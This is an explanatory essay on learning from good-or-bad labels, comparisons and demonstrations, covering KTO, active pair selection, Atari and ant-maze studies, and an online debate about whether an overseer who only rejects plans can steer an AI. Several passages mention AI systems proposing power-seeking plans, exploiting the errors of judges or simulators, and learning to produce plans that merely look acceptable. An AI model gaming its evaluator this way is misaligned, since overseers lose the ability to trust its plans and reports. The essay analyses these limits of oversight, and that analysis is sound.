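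With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a language model can write 10⁵⁰⁰ different texts of 100 tokens. It doesn't choose among them at random, because earlier training on a vast amount of human writing has made most of the unacceptable ones very unlikely. If 20% of its answers are acceptable, it takes five tries on average to produce one, and only 2.8% of groups of 16 answers contain none. A good-or-bad label then carries about 0.72 bits of information, out of a maximum of one.

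Human raters' labels can work for the same reason. In 2024, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from answers that people have marked as good or bad, with no need for pairs. For each answer, let r be the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to write it now than before training, and let z be an estimate of how far the model has moved on average. KTO tries to increase

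σ(β·(r − z)) for a good answer and σ(β·(z − r)) for a bad one,

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β controls how sharply the value changes. Good answers become more likely relative to the average and bad ones less likely.

Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or beat methods that learn from pairs, on models with one billion to 30 billion parameters. It could also match direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known pairwise method, with up to 90% fewer good examples. But in a later paper, *SimPO* (2024), Meng, Xia and Chen found that KTO did worse than DPO in all four of their set-ups on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges answers to everyday requests.

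Neither result shows much about problems where good answers are very rare, because both studies started from collections that already contained plenty of them. If every answer in a collection were bad, KTO would still make those answers less likely, whereas GRPO would do nothing. But the labels wouldn't indicate which of the countless other answers to write instead.

### Choosing which answers to compare

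Comparisons can still greatly reduce the feedback needed when a model already writes acceptable answers. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, March 2026) presented a method that chooses which two answers to show the evaluator. A nine-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each request. For every pair of answers, a hundred small neural networks predicted how likely the evaluator was to prefer one to the other. The method then showed the evaluator the pair on which the networks' predictions varied most.

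If all the networks give a 50% chance, the variance is zero. If half of them give 10% and the other half 90%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and the labeller's answer will show which half is right. The method therefore avoids pairs that are merely hard to tell apart. For a request to classify the tone of a text, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

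With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method performed as well as a standard one did with 200,000, a measured gain of more than tenfold. The standard method collected all its choices on answers from the original model before training began. The new method updated the model after every 64 requests, so the gain comes from continuous learning as well as from the choice of pairs.

A larger model, trained on real human choices, simulated the evaluator and also judged the final results, so no people took part in the comparison. If the trained model had learned to exploit the simulator's faults, that would also have raised its score.

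The researchers also project a thousandfold gain, with one million choices doing the work of one billion. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to each method's results,

w(n) = 1 − 0.5·(n/a)⁻ᵇ,

where w is the share of comparisons won against the original model after n choices, and a and b are constants chosen to fit the data. They then extended both curves. One billion choices is 5,000 times the 200,000 requests available for training, so a small error in the standard method's curve could change the projected gain enormously.

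## Can a person who rejects every proposal still steer the learner?

The needle-in-a-haystack problem also appears in a debate about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. Here the candidates are plans, and an overseer reads each one and approves or rejects it. Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (also circulated with "Consequentialism" in place of "Goal Directedness"), retells a conversation with John Wentworth about asking an AI system for a plan to cure cancer. Most possible plans would not work, and Wentworth argues that most of the ones that would work involve acquiring resources in ways that are hostile to human values. Raemon argues that a researcher who relied on reading the plans and refusing the hostile ones might not be able to tell which were hostile, and would have to read a great many before she reached a good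 one.

In *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, jsteinhardt did not see why it matters whether 1% of plans are good or 0.00000001%. If the overseer has any way of telling good plans from bad ones, a program can search for plans that pass. Singling out one plan in a hundred takes about 7 bits and one in ten billion takes about 33, and jsteinhardt did not consider that a clear qualitative difference. Another user, habryka, asked how the search would work if judging a single plan took ten hours of thinking about its consequences.

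Together, the post and habryka's objections make the following argument:

1. Acceptable plans are a tiny share of all plans.
2. The overseer can only approve or reject a plan.
3. The learner has no prior leaning towards acceptable plans.
4. Therefore, rejections alone will not lead it to one.

By habryka's estimate, the overseer would have to read 100 million plans to expect a single approval, which would take about 100,000 years. This is too low because the share under discussion, 0.00000001%, is 1 in 10 billion, so the reading would take over 11 million years.

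jsteinhardt accepted the conclusion for a case in which the only signal is "good" or "bad" and the rejected plans are otherwise indistinguishable. The disagreement was about whether an overseer would ever be in that position.

### A ten-step plan with one bad step

Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with ten options, and only one option is right at each step. Then only one of the ten billion possible plans is acceptable, which is the share jsteinhardt named. The learner's first plan is right at every step except step 7.

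If the overseer only rejects the plan, she rules out one of ten billion plans. The learner doesn't know how close the plan was to the acceptable one, so it has to try another five billion on average. If someone told it that exactly one step was wrong, only 90 plans would remain (ten steps with nine other options each), and it would have to try about 45 of them on average.

If she ranks each new plan against the best one so far, the learner can test the steps in order. It changes step 1, which makes two steps bad, and she calls the new plan worse, so the learner knows step 1 was right and restores it. The same happens with steps 2 to 6. When it changes step 7 to another wrong option, she calls the plans equal, which shows that neither option is right. It then tries the other options for step 7 until she approves. The whole search takes 11 more plans on average, or 9.5 if the bad step is equally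 likely to be anywhere.

If the person marks step 7 as the faulty step, the learner keeps the other steps unchanged and needs to propose five more plans on average, and nine at most.

A learner that starts from a random plan has about nine bad steps to correct:

| Feedback | Further plans, one bad step | Further plans, random start |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection only | 5 billion | 5 billion |
| Ranking against the best so far | 9.5 | About 46 |
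| Marking the first bad step | 5 | 45 |
| Marking every bad step | 5 | About 8.5 |

When the learner starts from a random point, marking one fault at a time is hardly better than ranking, because the learner still has to correct the steps one by one. If the person marks every fault, the learner can try new options for all the bad steps at once.

### What ranking and marking require

jsteinhardt proposed training a neural network to imitate the overseer's judgements, then using reinforcement learning to find plans that the network rates highly. This method can't start from rejections alone, because if the overseer has rejected everything so far, a network can match all her labels by rejecting every plan, which would give the search no direction. jsteinhardt answered that people would compare plans instead, as they did when Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip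 in 2017. The overseer could also label the part of a plan that led her to reject it.

habryka replied that this changes the problem. Ranking would help, but at ten hours per judgement it would not yield 33 bits in any reasonable time. In the ten-step example it does. Reading 46 plans takes 460 hours, or about 12 working weeks. But the example is generous, because the overseer can always tell which plan has fewer bad steps, and correcting one step never spoils another.

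jsteinhardt also thought that 33 bits was far too optimistic, and gave even odds that the real requirement was between 1,000 and 100,000. If each comparison takes ten hours and conveys at most one bit, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need at least 5 years for the lower figure and 500 for the higher one. Judgements can be much quicker. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, estimate that a person comparing video clips of about 1.7 seconds provides a few hundred bits an hour. At 300 bits an hour, the same range takes between about 3 and 333 hours. However, clips this short help only if the difference between good and bad behaviour shows within them. A plan's harm may become clear only after the overseer has worked through all of it.

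jsteinhardt and habryka were partly talking about different obstacles. jsteinhardt did not expect a fundamental barrier after the first 100 bits, but allowed for engineering and cost obstacles. habryka objected largely on cost. If a system gives a right answer once in a billion attempts and each attempt costs a dollar, finding a right answer costs about a billion dollars, even with a perfect checker. habryka doubted that this price would usually fall close to one dollar.

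Of the replies, habryka found marking faults more promising, but had doubts that people would work out how to do it for plans like these. In the example, every fault belongs to one step, but a real plan might order a chemical in one step and heat it in a later one, and only the combination might be dangerous. If the overseer marked either step, the learner might wrongly avoid that step in every plan. She might also reject a plan because she can't follow it, and then have no particular step to mark.

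In some problems, no failure is better than another, so there is nothing to rank. habryka's example was reversing a hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled code. Anyone can quickly check whether an input produces the target code, but a nearly right input gives a code that looks no closer to the target than a random one. habryka also compared the general claim to the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve. jsteinhardt answered that the missing signal is a statistical problem, while P versus NP concerns computation. Neural networks also succeed at a kind of optimisation that is intractable in the worst case, so worst-case theory would have led people to underestimate them.

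jsteinhardt then limited the claim to the large majority of problems that come up in machine learning. For those, people who can recognise good answers can also find them, given enough engineering. habryka objected that it is easy to recognise a novel as good as Harry Potter but hard to get an AI system to write one.

Ranking therefore works only if the overseer can see that some failures are better than others, and if the better ones lead to an acceptable plan through changes that the learner can find. The hash function fails the first condition, and the ten-step plan meets both. Gradings such as the straight-line distance to the dock behind the wall meet the first but fail the second, because they lead the learner away from the target.

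### What the learner tends to propose

The claim that acceptable plans are rare is about all possible plans, but a learner need not draw from them evenly. In comments on the post, which his views had prompted, Richard Ngo asked which tasks require a dangerous system and pointed out that the argument has the same form for beating a grandmaster at chess, where it clearly doesn't hold. Nearly every sequence of moves is useless against a grandmaster, but a chess program, as another commenter noted, searches through moves and evaluates their consequences.

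Even a moderate leaning makes a large difference when a plan has many steps. Suppose the learner chooses each of the ten steps independently, and the overseer only approves or rejects:

| Chance of the right option at each step | Average number of plans until approval |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10 trillion |
| 10% (no leaning) | 10 billion |
| 50% | 1,024 |
| 80% | 9 |

At 80%, the overseer needs about 93 hours, and "approve" and "reject" are enough. This is why a language model that already solves some of its problems can learn from pass-or-fail rewards.

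A learner may instead tend to avoid acceptable plans, as in the table's first row. habryka suspected that an AI system would propose unacceptable plans for a structural reason and produce its rare good ones by luck. habryka compared the system, in a self-described bad analogy, to a Go program that loses 99.999% of its games against an expert program. Identifying its few wins would not necessarily let anyone turn it into a program that wins half the time.

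jsteinhardt's remedy for such a bias was to minimise

F(x) + c·A(x),

where F is the cost that the system originally minimised, A measures how strongly the overseer disapproves of plan x, and c is a weight. Raising c makes her approval count for more. However, this also depends on graded judgements. If she has rejected every plan so far and A is 1 for each of them, the second term adds the same amount to all of them, and no value of c changes which plan comes out best.

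jsteinhardt also suggested that a very capable system could predict which plans people would approve without having seen any approved examples, because it would have an accurate model of the people. It could then discard most plans before anyone read them. But the predictions would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose the predictor passes the one acceptable plan in ten billion and wrongly passes one in a million of the rest. The overseer receives about 10,000 plans and reads 5,000 of them on average before she finds the right one, which takes 25 working years. If the predictor wrongly passes only one in a billion, she receives about 11 plans and reads six. A system that searches for predicted approval may also learn to exploit the predictor's errors, as language models do with the judges that grade them.

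### When the overseer approves the wrong plan

The argument so far assumes that the overseer makes no mistakes. In the same exchange, JBlack supposed that she wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million. If there are 100 harmful plans for every good one, she approves 10,000 good plans for each harmful one. If there are 10⁵⁰, she approves 10⁴⁴ harmful plans for each good one. The learner then can't rely on her approval to identify a good plan, and rewarding approved plans teaches it to produce plans that merely look acceptable.

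jsteinhardt answered that she could check again and combine several sources of information. With independent checks that each miss one harmful plan in a million, nine would be enough to restore the ratio of 10,000 good plans to each harmful one, even in the second case. JBlack replied that the checks would not be independent. Suppose one harmful plan in a billion has a flaw that all the checks miss. Then 10⁴¹ harmful plans pass for each good one, however many checks she adds. Rarity therefore matters in a way that counting 7 or 33 bits doesn't show, because it determines how reliable her approval has to be.

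Finer feedback can reduce this problem by leading the learner to good plans after dozens of proposals instead of billions, so she has fewer chances to approve a harmful one. But if the harmful plans she would mistakenly approve also look good to her when she ranks them, her rankings will lead the learner towards them.

### Demonstrations in Atari games

A person can also bias the learner toward certain behaviour by demonstrating the task. Ibarz and colleagues tested this in 2018 on nine Atari games, without showing the learner the score.

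1. The learner imitates recorded games by an expert player.
2. An annotator compares pairs of short clips of the learner's own play.
3. A neural network estimates a reward from the comparisons.
4. The learner plays to collect that reward, and the annotator compares new clips.

In most experiments, the annotator was a program that knew the game's score and made up to 6,800 comparisons per game. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where random play rarely scores, the learner made no progress from comparisons alone but learned to play both games when demonstrations were added. In Hero, additional comparisons didn't help without demonstrations. In Q\*bert, a learner with demonstrations did better after 1,100 comparisons than one without them did after 6,800. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, was enough for a significant improvement.

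Comparisons alone failed here even though the annotator could do more than approve or reject. Ibarz and colleagues explain that if the learner reaches only a narrow range of situations, the clips are too similar for the annotator to convey much. An annotator that is a program comparing clips by score also has little basis for ranking two clips when neither contains any points, so its comparisons provide hardly more guidance than labelling every clip "bad".

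The researchers thought that people might do better than the program in these games because they could reward promising exploration before it earned points. Human annotators did prefer clips in which the learner seemed to explore in a particular direction. But their preferences produced what the paper calls "reward pits", which trapped the learner in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, the learner did clearly worse with human comparisons than with the program's, partly because the annotators penalised the character's death, which doesn't lower the game's score.

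Demonstrations could also make the learner worse, as they did in Enduro, where the expert played relatively poorly. In Private Eye, adding comparisons to imitation seriously damaged performance unless the researchers also turned the demonstrations into comparisons, by pairing clips of the expert's play with clips of the learner's early play and automatically marking the expert's as better.

Later work has extended the idea to language models. Qu and colleagues, for example, used the openings of human-written solutions as hints. But nobody can demonstrate a cure for cancer, so an overseer could at most demonstrate parts of a plan for one, or plans for easier problems.

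### Learning from the best failures in an ant maze

*Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that doesn't need an expert's demonstrations. In the paper's maze task, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", had to learn to walk and then find its way through a maze, with a reward only for reaching the goal. PEBBLE, a method that estimates a reward from comparisons and then maximises it, never received a positive reward from the maze.

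Their own method, LOPE, keeps the eight best runs so far, even if none of them reached the goal. After each batch of new runs, it adjusts the policy twice, first to collect more of the maze's reward and then to make the learner's runs more like the eight preferred ones. It measures the distance between a new run and a preferred run by

d = E[k(s, s′)] − 2·E[k(s, v)] + E[k(v, v′)],

where s and s′ are states drawn at random from the new run, v and v′ are states drawn from the preferred run, and k is the similarity of two states. Suppose each run stays in a single state, and k is 1 for identical states. The distance is then 2 − 2k(s, v). If the similarity between the two states rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the distance falls from 1.8 to 1.0. The learner therefore gets a signal for approaching the preferred run before it earns any reward.

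LOPE reached the goal and learned faster than all the other methods. Two standard methods that received the maze's reward but no preferences never reached the goal. In a separate test, the learner had to find a key, open a door and reach a treasure on a 26-by-36 grid. LOPE never found the treasure when the researchers removed the preferences. When they instead removed the step that uses the reward, it found the treasure but learned slowly.

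The preferred runs served as demonstrations, although the learner had produced them itself. PEBBLE uses preferences to estimate a reward, while LOPE keeps the preferred route itself. Wang and colleagues believe this extra information explains the difference. The comparison doesn't establish this, because LOPE also learned directly from the maze's reward.

A rule, rather than a person, evaluated the ant's runs. It used three waypoints: the maze's two corners and the goal. It ranked runs higher if they reached more distant waypoints, and among runs that reached the same waypoint, it favoured those that were faster and used less effort. Such a rule can rank two failed runs correctly even when the way to the goal first leads away from it. But whoever chose the waypoints already knew the route, whereas an overseer reading plans to cure cancer would not know which steps lead to a cure.
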